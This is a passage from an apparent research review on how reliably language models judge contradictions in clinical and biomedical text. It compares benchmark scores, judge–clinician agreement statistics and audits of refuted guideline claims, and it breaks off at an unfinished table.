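If the 18 disputed labels count in GPT-4's favour, its accuracy rises from 90.6% to 94.4%. The higher figure could be too high, because Liu and colleagues reviewed only the pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with the label, so any pair on which it agreed with a wrong label still counts as correct. GPT-4 did much worse on pairs that required radiology expertise, with a macro F1 of 78.8 compared with 93.6 on the others.

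Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) report more recent MedNLI scores in *HealMed*, a benchmark in nine languages. They took 150 MedNLI pairs in English and had two medical experts check each translation. Their prompt listed the three labels without defining them and required a single-letter reply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for nine of the 14 models.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | Portuguese | Japanese | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
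|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91 | 93 | 90 | 93 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 85 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 89 | 87 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91 | 89 | 89 | 87 | 87 | 83 | 87 | 82 | 77 |
| o4-mini | 91 | 90 | 87 | 87 | 84 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 85 | 82 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 84 | 82 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 84 | 76 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
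| MedGemma 27B | 82 | 75 | 85 | 88 | 79 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 78 | 80 | 57 | 33 |
| MediPhi 3.8B | 86 | 78 | 83 | 77 | 61 | 59 | 38 | 38 | 39 |

The newest model in the table, Claude Sonnet 5, dates from June 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The test barely separates the models in English any more. With 150 pairs, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and MediPhi, a small medical model, got one more English pair right than GPT-5.4. Scores differ far more in Swahili and Zulu, and Qwen2.5 does no better than guessing in Zulu. So an evaluator who has checked a judge only in English has little reason to trust it in Zulu, especially if it is an open model.

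The best English scores are also higher than the radiologists' agreement of about 85% in the MedNLI pilot. This suggests that some of the remaining errors are disputes about the label, as some of GPT-4's were. It doesn't show that the models are better than clinicians at inference, because the pairs and the people were different.

*HealMed* does not break the MedNLI scores down by label, so they don't show how often these models report false contradictions. Claude Sonnet 5 got 13 of the 150 English pairs wrong. If a third of the pairs have each label, it could have reported false contradictions on anywhere from zero to 13% of the roughly 100 pairs that are not contradictions. Even a model that made no errors on those pairs could have a true rate of up to about 3%. The test is therefore too small to rule out a 2% rate, which could account for every contradiction reported for the best system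 in K-QA.

### Tests without a neutral label

Some clinical tests have no neutral label. In NLI4CT, a shared task in which research teams competed in 2023 and 2024, the model must decide whether a section from one or two breast cancer trial reports entails or contradicts a statement about the trials. A model that treats missing information as a conflict may lose no points on such a test, because it cannot answer that the report leaves the matter open.

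Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2024), in *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, describe an entry that shows how the scoring works. The organisers used three scores. The first was F1 for entailment. The second, faithfulness, measured whether a model changed its answer when an edit turned an entailed statement into a contradicted one. The third, consistency, measured whether the model kept its answer when an edit left the correct label unchanged. Two of the models that Aguiar and colleagues trained gave the same answer to all or nearly all of the pairs:

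| System | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, always "contradiction" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Clinical-Longformer, almost always "entailment" | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Flan-T5-large with two examples, the team's best | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Always answering "contradiction" earned perfect faithfulness because every pair used for that score was a contradiction. It also beat the team's best system on consistency, and almost always answering "entailment" beat that system on F1. The highest faithfulness on the official leaderboard, 0.95, went to a team whose F1 was 0.06, which suggests that its system also answered "contradiction" nearly every time. The three scores are informative only when read together. Another team reached 0.78, 0.92 and 0.81 on them, which no constant answer could achieve.

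Plain accuracy would not have corrected for a bias towards reporting contradictions, because 67% of the test pairs were contradictions. Aguiar and colleagues tried a prompt that included an example of incorrect reasoning alongside a correct one. With it, Flan-T5 recognised only 20% of the entailments but 82% of the contradictions, and its overall accuracy was 61%. With the prompt behind the team's best entry, it recognised 44% of the entailments and 64% of the contradictions, but its overall accuracy was lower, at about 57%. An evaluator choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore pick the first, which made the model more inclined to report contradictions. These models were small even for 2024, but the scoring would favour the same bias in a newer one.

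Forcing neutral pairs into two labels can also make the official answers questionable. BioNLI, the other inference test in *HealMed*, allows only entailment and contradiction, and its contradictions are altered versions of true conclusions. In one example, the premise describes a study of whether sucralfate prevents duodenal ulcers in rats, and the hypothesis is that a different drug, tubastatin A, prevents them. The official label is contradiction, but the shortened premise printed in the paper doesn't mention tubastatin A. Judging by that version, the pair should be neutral. The best English score on BioNLI was 79%, compared with 91% on MedNLI, even though guessing is easier with two labels than with three. Labels like this one may account for some of the gap.

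### Knowing a fact and applying it

A judge may mislabel a sentence pair even when it can distinguish the medical terms involved. In a related test, GPT-4 treated "Lungs are hyperinflated but clear" as a paraphrase of a longer sentence about well-expanded, clear lungs, although hyperinflation is abnormal. When Liu and colleagues shortened the sentences to "Lungs are hyperinflated" and "Lungs are well-expanded", GPT-4 could tell them apart.

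Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to measure this gap. They wrote 40 inference items, ten in each of four categories, and paired each item with two true-or-false statements about the medical point it depended on. One item describes a patient with severe kidney disease who takes a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The hypothesis is that the treatment will control her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The paired statements are about whether that dose is dangerous for someone with her kidney function. Six models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, answered every item and true-or-false statement ten times, both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

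| What the item tests | Correct labels | Correct probes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether results show that a treatment caused an outcome | 46% | 93% |
| Whether a drug and dose suit a particular patient | 5% | 96% |
| Whether the evidence supports a diagnosis | 24% | 93% |
| How serious a risk is | 9% | 86% |

These figures are averages of the published scores for all six models under both prompts. They give an overall accuracy of about 21% on the labels, although the paper's headline figure is 25%. Both are below the 33% expected from guessing. The models were consistent, giving their most common answer to an item 87% of the time on average. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but lack the internal structure to reason with it, and that scaling alone will not fix this.

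The labels are a problem for this conclusion. In one item, eight of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the hypothesis is that the drug speeds healing. Without a comparison group, this result can't show whether it does, so the correct label is neutral. Jullien and colleagues say so when they discuss the models' answers, yet their template for generating such items gives the label as contradiction. If they scored the answers against the template, they marked correct answers as wrong.

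The label "contradiction" is similarly doubtful for the metformin item. A dangerous prescription may still lower blood sugar, so the label partly equates "unsafe" with "ineffective". One model answered "neutral", explaining that metformin is not known to protect the kidneys, and the paper counts this as a failure. Models that score near zero but give the same answers each time may be consistently interpreting the question differently from its writers.

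The instructions differed too. The probe prompt told the models to use established medical knowledge, while the main prompt asked only how the statement related to the premise. Each true probe also spelled out the point that the model would otherwise have had to come up with on its own. Some of the gap may therefore come from this help.

At least one item shows a clear error that would matter in a judge. In it, a woman has fever, flank pain, painful urination and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, but her physician suggests a pulled muscle. The hypothesis is that she has a urinary tract infection. In some runs, a model wrote that the evidence supported the hypothesis, then answered "contradiction" because the physician disagreed. A judge that follows a stated opinion over the evidence would report false contradictions whenever a chart contains a mistaken diagnosis.

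Because the test has ten items of each kind, Jullien and colleagues describe their conclusions as indicative rather than definitive. No results for newer models on these items appear to have been published as of December 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap persists.

### Conflicts explained by context

Two medical findings can seem to conflict when they are about different patients, treatments or settings. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a contextual contradiction, as opposed to a direct one. Its example concerns the laboratory threshold for deciding whether the antibiotic colistin will work against a bacterium. One claim is that a threshold of 2 mg/L correctly identifies treatable infections in Greek intensive care units, and the other is that the same threshold misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in a Thai study. Both can be true because the bacterial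 strains and laboratory methods may differ. The pair is therefore neutral under the strict definition of contradiction, but a judge that overlooks the two locations could easily flag it as a contradiction.

Their benchmark contains 11,865 pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. For each pair, a model has to choose among six types of relation, including direct contradiction, contextual contradiction and no conflict. It also has to identify what differs between the studies, such as the population, the intervention or the clinical setting. The main results come from 842 test pairs whose abstracts do not appear in the training data:

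| Model | Accuracy | F1 for contextual contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedBERT, trained on the benchmark | 69% | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B, without training | 55% | 0.39 |

In an earlier version of the benchmark, 94% of the test pairs had at least one abstract that also appeared in the training data, and the trained model's F1 for contextual contradictions was 0.52. The score later dropped by 12 points, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to the removal of this overlap.

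The low scores are hard to interpret because the labels came from a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, supplemented by simple rules in the training data. A model could lose points for being right where Qwen was wrong. When Hossain and colleagues compared Qwen's labels with those of a model from another family, they matched on 64% of pairs, with a kappa of only 0.20. In a pilot with 100 pairs, a larger Qwen model found 37 contextual contradictions, while the rules found three. There are no clinicians' labels to show which count is closer to the truth.

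The benchmark also has too few direct contradictions for reliable scoring; only "contextual contradiction" and "no conflict" are common enough. It therefore can't yet show whether a judge that correctly doesn't flag the colistin pair would still catch two claims that can't both be true.

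## Comparisons of judges with clinicians

Statements from real summaries and answers don't come with labels, as constructed test pairs do, so researchers ask clinicians to label them and count how often the judge agrees. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which a language model judged medical text. In the 13 studies it compared on raw agreement, the judge agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The lowest figure was for GPT-5.2 sorting links between biomedical terms into four categories, and the highest was for a panel of four models scoring multiple-choice questions based on guidelines.

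These tasks have little in common, and the median doesn't show how well judges recognise contradictions. The review also reports that one judge agreed with experts on 80% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating was far more common than the others. Recognising altered facts is a large part of judging contradictions, and Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell from 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form to 0.24 when the researchers had altered them.

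### Any expert or the majority

Li and colleagues also point out that one judge's score depended on which experts' verdict counted as correct. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries. For each pair, which summarized the same medical text, they picked the better summary or declared a tie. The judge matched at least one expert on 83% of the pairs, but matched the majority's decision on only about 51%.

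The gap is this wide because the experts rarely agreed. All four gave the same answer on 19.2% of pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. The average kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets.

Because the experts disagree so often, a judge can easily match at least one of them. When all four agree, a random guess among the three possible answers has a one in three chance of matching them. When exactly three agree, the experts have given two different answers, so a guess has a two in three chance of matching at least one of them. On the remaining 46% of pairs, they have given two or three different answers, so the chance is at least two in three. Random guessing would therefore match at least one expert on between 60% and 76% of all pairs. The judge's 83% is only 7 to 23 percentage points higher.

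The majority standard has a different problem, which is that the experts often had no clear majority. Chen and colleagues treated an even split as a tie. In 12 of the 42 pairs on which the judge matched no expert, it declared a tie and the experts were split two against two. A tie is a reasonable verdict on such a pair, but it counts as a failure if the judge has to match an individual expert. There were only seven pairs in which the judge preferred a summary that none of the four experts preferred.

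Choosing the better summary is more a matter of taste than deciding whether two texts conflict. But both tasks have three options (entailment, neutral and contradiction in the second), so the same arithmetic applies. If clinicians disagree about the labels, a judge can score well or poorly depending on how the evaluator combines their votes.

### VeriFact's 13,290 statements

The most detailed evidence on this comes from VeriFact, the system of Chung and colleagues. They used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, with two accounts of each patient's hospital stay, one written by the patient's clinician and the other written from the notes by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. They split the accounts in two ways, into 4,182 whole sentences and into 9,108 single claims. The same Llama model extracted the claims and acted as the judge.

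For each statement, the system searched the patient's notes for up to 50 relevant facts and gave them to the judge as the premise. Three clinicians labelled each statement without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and the majority vote became the final label. They chose three different labels for 478 statements, and further physicians settled those.

The clinicians could search all of the patient's notes, whereas the judge was given only the retrieved facts. Its verdict could therefore fit those facts but be wrong given the full record. The judge agreed with the final label on 70.9% of the single claims from model-written summaries when given five facts per statement, and on 88.8% when given 50. Merging the two negative labels, "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed", would raise the five-fact figure only to 72.1%. Most of the extra errors with five facts were therefore about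 whether the record supported a claim, probably because the supporting note was not among those facts.

Chung and colleagues emphasise that the judge reached 92.7% agreement, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. They infer that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the 92.7% is agreement with a majority vote on sentences, while the 88.5% is agreement between two clinicians on single claims. K-QA's validation also compares agreement with a majority to agreement between individuals. When two clinicians outvote a third, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians agree with the majority. The third column below uses this to estimate how often an average clinician agreed with the final label. It ignores the 478 three-way splits; including them would lower the estimates by about half a point overall.

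| Statements | Two clinicians agree | Average clinician agrees with final label (estimate) | Judge agrees with final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims, model-written summaries | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Sentences, model-written summaries | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Single claims, human-written summaries | 73.3% | 87% | 64.9% |
| Sentences, human-written summaries | 66.6% | 83% | 66.8% |

By this estimate, the judge was as good as an average clinician on sentences from model-written summaries, about five points worse on single claims from those summaries, and much worse on human-written text. The estimate slightly favours the clinicians because their votes helped form the majority. It also favours the judge, because the judge's figures are the best from the 72 settings that Chung and colleagues tried on the same statements.

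VeriFact's 89% agreement applies only to single claims from model-written summaries, but the review by Li and colleagues reports it for all 13,290 statements. Most of the statements came from human-written summaries, where agreement never exceeded 67%, so agreement over the whole set must be below 80%.

### "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed"

Human-written summaries were harder to judge partly because the people who wrote them knew more than the notes contain. MIMIC-III includes notes from intensive care but not from ordinary wards or outpatient clinics, and notes never record everything that staff and patients say to each other. Many statements in these summaries therefore don't appear in the record. The right label for them is "Not Addressed", but the judge tended to choose "Not Supported".

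For single claims from human-written summaries, merging the two negative labels raised agreement between the judge and the clinicians from 64.9% to 79.0% with the same settings. So on about 14% of these claims, both found no full support but chose different negative labels. For sentences, the gain was 11 points, from 66.8% to 77.9%. For model-written summaries, it was half a point or less, because few of their statements lacked support. Even there, in one of the best settings, the judge never labeled a sentence "Not Addressed".

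One of the paper's examples shows the inconsistency. Llama's summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct included a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) and vomiting. The judge found neither in the facts it received, but it labelled the vomiting "Not Addressed" and the cardiomyopathy "Not Supported". Its stated reason for the second label was that the facts described extensive heart problems but didn't mention cardiomyopathy. Both should have been "Not Addressed" under the definitions in the judge's prompt.

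The prompt may be part of the cause. Under it, the judge first decides whether the facts address the statement, and only then whether they fully support it. A record that lists many heart problems arguably addresses the patient's heart, even if it never mentions cardiomyopathy. The clinicians' instructions were ambiguous too. They defined "Not Supported" as "not supported, partially supported, or contradicted" and "Not Addressed" as not mentioned, but in ordinary English a claim that the record doesn't mention is also not supported by it.

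The judge gave the label "Not Supported" to one other statement in this summary, which said the patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. According to the nurses' notes, he was intubated for a procedure. The statement matches the notes on the intubation but not on the reason, so a reader could call it partly supported or contradicted. An evaluator who counted every "Not Supported" label as a contradiction would find two in this summary, which has at most one.

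In a second example, a patient arrived at hospital confused. His doctors blamed an infection, but a nurse had written that he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, in place of his methadone the day before. The judge had to check the statement that this swap caused the confusion. When the system listed the retrieved facts by relevance, the judge chose "Not Supported" and cited the infection. When it listed the same seven facts by date, the judge chose "Supported" and cited the nurse's note, although the note records only the swap and not any effect of it. Across the whole dataset, the order of the facts made little difference to agreement, and Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was insensitive to it. However, average agreement can stay stable while individual verdicts change, if the changes offset each other.

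### How far clinicians agree on the labels

Chung and colleagues report agreement between clinicians both as a percentage and as Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa. The two share a formula but differ in how they calculate p_e, the agreement expected by chance. For K labels, AC1 uses

p_e = [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + … + π_K(1 − π_K)] / (K − 1)

where π₁ is the share of all ratings that use the first label, π₂ the share that use the second, and so on. Under kappa, chance agreement rises towards 1 as one label becomes dominant. Under AC1, it falls towards 0.

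Kappa and AC1 can differ widely. The two raters in the earlier example, who each call 10% of pairs contradictory and agree on 90% of pairs, have a kappa of 0.44. For AC1, p_e is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.88. Statisticians developed AC1 because kappa can be surprisingly low when raters agree on almost everything. But raters can have a high AC1 because they agree on the common label, even if they disagree about the rare one, which matters most when judging contradictions. An AC1 from one study also can't be compared with a kappa from another.

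For single claims from model-written summaries, the clinicians' AC1 was 0.88. But the picture changes when the statements are grouped by the labels they received:

| Statements that at least one clinician labelled | Number | Agreement between two clinicians | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 10,835 | 66–89% | 0.58 to 0.88 |
| Not Supported | 3,402 | 31–34% | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Not Addressed | 3,979 | 31–51% | 0.02 to 0.34 |

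The ranges cover the two kinds of summary and the two kinds of statement. An AC1 near zero is partly a result of how the group is selected, so it doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians choose "Not Supported" at random. With three clinicians, agreement on a statement is 100% if all three match, 33% if two do, and zero if none do. One stray "Not Supported" vote puts an otherwise clear statement in the group, where it counts as 33%. A group of only such statements would have 33% agreement even if the clinicians were usually careful.

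At least one clinician chose "Not Supported" for 3,402 statements, but all three chose it for only about 140 to 270 of those, or fewer than one in ten. This estimate comes from the average agreement on the 3,402 statements, which was 31% to 34%. They include all 478 three-way splits, which count as zero agreement because each label received one vote. Some unanimous statements must offset those zeros, but if clinicians had often agreed on "Not Supported", the average would be well above 33%.

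Clinicians agreed more often that something was missing from the record ("Not Addressed") than that it was "Not Supported". In human-written summaries, agreement on statements with at least one "Not Addressed" vote was 46% for single claims and 51% for sentences. Agreement on "Not Supported" may be weaker because that label combines contradiction with partial support. These data can't show whether clinicians would agree more on contradiction alone, because they had no separate label for it.

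### What to measure a judge against

Whether the judge is right to call a statement "Not Supported" depends on how many clinicians must agree. Accepting any clinician's vote gives 3,402 correct answers, while requiring a unanimous vote gives no more than about 270, and a majority vote falls in between. The same verdicts could therefore have high precision under one rule and very low precision under another. Chung and colleagues have released the clinicians' labels and the judge's verdicts, so other evaluators could report precision separately for statements with one, two and three votes.

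A fair comparison between a judge and a clinician must also hold both to the same standard. The simplest way is to measure how well the judge agrees with each clinician and how well the clinicians agree with each other. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) did this for a judge that decides whether a hospital summary covers each sentence of the patient's notes. Two internal medicine clinicians labelled 300 sentences as "not related", "indirectly related" or "directly included", without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. The paper measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalised confusion between the first and last labels more than confusion between neighbouring ones.

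The two clinicians had a weighted kappa of 0.647 with each other. The judge, GPT-5-mini, had a weighted kappa of 0.454 with one clinician and 0.414 with the other, so it agreed with each clinician less than they agreed with each other. This comparison doesn't depend on how votes are combined.

*OmitEHR* uses a looser standard to evaluate its main product, a tool that lists important facts missing from a summary. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed ten candidate omissions per summary from this tool and ten from a pipeline in which a language model rated the importance of every sentence. An omission counted as confirmed if either clinician accepted it. On average, they confirmed 5.6 of the tool's ten candidates and 3.3 of the pipeline's. The comparison is fair because the same rule applies to both, but the counts would be lower if both clinicians had to agree.

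With more raters, researchers can keep the majority vote and still treat people and models alike. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of discharge summaries for 30 patients, seven physicians set the standard for a jury of language models. To estimate how well a single physician would do, the researchers compared each one with the majority of the other six, so that no physician's own vote counted towards the standard, and averaged the seven results. With three clinicians, leaving one out would leave only two, who often disagree.

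None of these methods helps when the clinicians agree on a wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that 18 of GPT-4's 45 apparent errors in radiology were arguably errors in the official label. A judge with access to the whole record may also detect a line that three hurried clinicians missed. To find such cases, someone has to review the statements on which the judge's verdict differs from a unanimous panel's, ideally without knowing which verdict is which.

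### Whole answers and single statements

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption, made so far in this report, that the judge should assess one statement at a time. They used electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient. GPT-4.1 answered 40 of these questions, and three physicians decided whether each answer was concordant with the specialist's. By majority vote, 20 of the answers were concordant.

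The researchers then tried two kinds of automatic evaluation. In one, a model read both answers in full and judged whether they agreed. In the other, a model split GPT-4.1's answer into claims, about 25 per answer, and checked each against the specialist's reply. An answer passed if the reply supported at least 80% of its claims. The best whole-answer judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority, compared with 0.40 for the claim-by-claim method.

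Because exactly half of the answers were concordant, the published kappas and F1 scores are enough to reconstruct the errors, assuming that F1 refers to the concordant label:

| Method | Discordant answers caught, out of 20 | Concordant answers wrongly flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, whole answers | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole answers | 16 | 2 |
| Claim by claim | 12 | 4 |

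The claim-by-claim method missed eight discordant answers, and its passing rule probably explains many of these misses. Of the claims, 41.0% were supported, 10.1% were not supported and 48.9% were not addressed by the specialist. With so few supported claims, the method could not have passed 24 of the 40 answers if unaddressed claims counted against an answer. It must have left those claims out, so a typical answer had about 13 claims that counted and could pass with two of them unsupported.

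According to the physicians, however, one or two key claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided the matter. If every claim has equal weight, a dozen minor agreements will outweigh a serious conflict. A stricter rule that fails any answer with an unsupported claim would probably flag many answers that the physicians accepted, because the average answer had about 2.5 such claims. Wu and colleagues found that no threshold worked very well. The share of supported claims separated concordant from discordant answers with an area under the curve of 0.745, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

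The result therefore shows that the share of supported claims is a poor guide to whether two answers agree on what matters, not that models are worse at labelling single claims. A claim-by-claim judge that weighted claims by their clinical importance might do better, but Wu and colleagues did not test one. A whole-answer judge also has a drawback, since it returns one verdict per answer and can't count contradictions.

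"Discordant" was also a broader category than contradiction. Under the judge's prompt, an answer was discordant if it recommended a drug or other intervention that the specialist had not recommended. This is a closed-world rule, under which the specialist's silence about a drug counts as disagreement. In one of the prompt's examples, the specialist wants new blood tests before changing the dose for a patient with an underactive thyroid, while the model raises the dose at once. A physician would want to know about the difference between these plans, but a judge of contradictions with the same rule would flag many harmless additions.

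Wu and colleagues describe the kappa of 0.75 for the judge, DeepSeek R1, as close to the physicians' range of 0.69 to 0.90. But that range compares each physician with a majority that includes the physician's own vote. Between pairs of physicians, kappa was only 0.34 to 0.59. The judge's kappa with individual physicians was 0.55 to 0.65, so on this fairer comparison it agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is uncertain with only 40 cases, and the 95% interval for the judge's kappa of 0.75 runs from 0.47 to 0.90.

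### When contradictions are rare

Most of these studies could not have measured how well a judge detects contradictions, because their labels don't separate contradiction from other problems. *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the largest collections of clinical text pairs, with 987,266 pairs from 2,168 notes at three hospital systems. GPT-4o labelled every pair as entailed or not entailed, and clinicians labelled 1,036 of them. The researchers tested versions of the judge's prompt on 40 pairs and kept the one with the best F1.

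Munnangi and colleagues check each fact a model extracted from a note against the note to find errors, and each sentence of the note against the extracted facts to find omissions. "Not entailed" can therefore mean that the model reversed a finding, invented one or left one out. Comparing GPT-4o's labels with clinicians' labels can show how reliably it recognises entailment, but even perfect agreement would not show its precision on contradictions.

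*OmitEHR* has a similar gap. Its label "not related" applies to a sentence in the notes when the summary makes no claim that the sentence supports. If the notes say that a patient has no penicillin allergy and the summary lists one, the sentence in the notes gets the same label as a sentence about a topic that the summary skips, so the contradiction would look like an omission.

The judge of Zhang and colleagues, which compares clinical claims with guideline quotes, has a separate label for contradiction, but few claims could have received it. Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotes to 98.0% of its 658 claims, and the judge found 97.7% of all the claims at least partly supported, which leaves about two that it could have labelled "not supported" or "contradicted". Across the eleven models that attached verbatim quotes to at least 90% of their claims, about 33 of nearly 6,500 claims, or 0.5%,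 could have received either label. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, but a random sample of 100 claims from these models would probably contain no contradiction verdicts, so agreement on it would mainly reflect how well the judge separates full from partial support.

Clinicians could label more statements, but this would take a lot of time. To estimate a precision of about 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers need around 96 contradiction verdicts. If the judge reports a contradiction for 2% of statements, they would need a random sample of about 4,800 statements to get that many. At the pace of VeriFact's clinicians, labelling the sample would take nearly 600 hours, with three labels per statement.

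Reviewing only the statements that the judge flagged would take about 12 hours and give the same estimate of precision. It would not reveal the contradictions that the judge missed, which are among the statements it accepted or left undecided. If one in 1,000 of those statements is a missed contradiction, clinicians would have to read 5,000 to find about five, so even a study the size of VeriFact could give only a rough estimate of recall.

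## Audits of the contradictions a judge reports

In an audit, reviewers take every verdict of one kind, such as every contradiction a judge reports, and decide which ones are correct. This measures precision with far less labelling than a random sample requires, but it doesn't measure recall. Knauer, Greß and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026). They had two models look for mistakes in 28 German cancer guidelines and checked every reported mistake by hand, so they don't know how many mistakes the models missed.

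Reviewing a random sample that includes unflagged statements gives some indication of how many errors a judge misses. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, built a checker for a database of claims about cancer mutations, and it flagged 278 of 1,431 entries. An expert could assess 245 of the flagged entries, and 91 of those (37%) needed revision, had revisions pending or had already been rejected. In a separate random sample of 90 entries, four of the 14 flagged entries and three of the 76 unflagged ones were wrong. The checker caught four of these seven errors, but seven errors are too few for a reliable estimate of recall.

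### 606 refuted claims about cardiology

Masimov and colleagues combined an audit of refuted claims with a smaller review of accepted ones. They prepared 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, of which 100 described a patient and 60 were about facts such as thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, then split each answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five retrieved guideline passages.

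They tried four ways of retrieving the passages. One divided the guidelines into large pieces and the other three into small pieces. Two of those three also restricted the search, either to the right guideline or to the right section of it. With three runs of each setup, GPT-4.1-mini refuted 606 claims on its first pass, and Masimov and colleagues sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Refutations | Distinct claims |
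|---|---|---|---|
| True error | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 (47%) | 59 |
| Verifier error | The claim is consistent with the guideline | 235 (39%) | 75 |
| Other source | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 (8%) | 18 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 |

Precision ranged from 44.7% with large pieces to 50.6% with small pieces from the correct section. About half of the reported contradictions were not true errors even in the best setup, which also relied on knowing which section each question came from.

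GPT-4.1-mini often refuted the same claim in several runs or setups, so the 606 refutations include many repeats. The 47% precision describes the refutations from a typical run. Counting each claim refuted in any run or setup only once lowers precision to 37% (59 of 160), because the true errors were refuted nearly five times each on average and the verifier errors about three times.

Precision also depends on what counts as a contradiction. A claim that gives a threshold from an old guideline does contradict the new guideline if the threshold has changed. Treating all 37 version mismatches as contradictions would raise precision to 53%. The 50 claims supported by other sources should still have been labeled "unverifiable", because the guideline didn't contradict them.

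Most of the 59 true errors were small. In 25 the claim gave a wrong number, and in 14 it changed the strength or direction of a recommendation, for example by presenting a treatment that "should be considered" as "recommended". These guidelines use the two phrases for different formal grades, so a claim that confuses them misstates the recommendation. In everyday health advice such a difference might not be a contradiction, as with K-QA's example about avoiding sweets.

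Other reviewers may accept looser contradictions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a patient switched from fondaparinux to apixaban, both drugs against blood clots, and a summary said only that the patient started apixaban. The jury of models flagged the summary, and the researchers considered the flag correct because the summary left out the earlier treatment. But a patient who switches to apixaban does start taking it, so an audit using the strict definition would treat the summary as incomplete rather than contradictory and count the flag as a false alarm.

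GPT-4.1-mini accepted 14,274 claims and refuted 322 that were not true errors, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. But these false alarms made up about half of its refutations, and the same may be true of K-QA's judge.

### Why a judge refutes a correct claim

Masimov and colleagues don't print any of the 235 verifier errors, but they suggest several causes. A retrieved passage may concern a different group of patients, or express the same value in other units or words. Splitting the answer into claims may also have changed a claim's meaning, so that the passage contradicts the claim but not the original answer.

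*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* gives more concrete causes of false contradictions, from the related task of finding errors in radiology reports. The simplest version of its system compared a report's header with its body and flagged differences in dates or small omissions from the patient's history as contradictions. These false flags disappeared once the researchers removed the header. The next version still produced many others because it compared sentences word by word, with little regard for anatomy or context. A third version rechecked each flagged sentence against the whole report and withdrew flags on statements that were acceptable in context.

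### Repeated runs

In a single run, GPT-4.1-mini refuted 36% to 41% of the 59 true errors. Combining three runs of the same setup raised this to between 71% and 80%. More than half of the errors caught in each setup turned up in just one run, and about 12% turned up in all three.

Masimov and colleagues attribute this instability to randomness in the models. But each run appears to have started with a newly written answer, so some errors may be missing from a run because GPT-5.4 didn't make them that time. The figures therefore mix inconsistent judging with inconsistent answering. They also leave out any error that GPT-4.1-mini accepted every time, because the audit could not find it.

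Comparing the retrieval setups avoids the first problem, because all four setups in a run used the same claims. Of the 55 distinct claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted in all four setups, 56% were true errors, compared with 26% of the 50 it refuted in only one, so repeated refutation is a useful sign of a true error. Still, 18 of the 55 were verifier errors, so changing the passages often didn't prevent the mistake.

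### A second opinion from GPT-5.4

Masimov and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt and passages and had it judge all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled refuted, along with 300 it had labelled supported. The two models agreed on whether to refute the claim in 74.2% of the 906 cases, with a kappa of 0.505.

GPT-4.1-mini had refuted two thirds of the audited claims, but only about 4% of claims in the full experiment. At that 4% rate, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4 would agree on about 95% of claims, but kappa would still be only about 0.48. GPT-5.4 confirmed just 63% of GPT-4.1-mini's refutations.

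| Audit class | Refuted by GPT-4.1-mini | Also refuted by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
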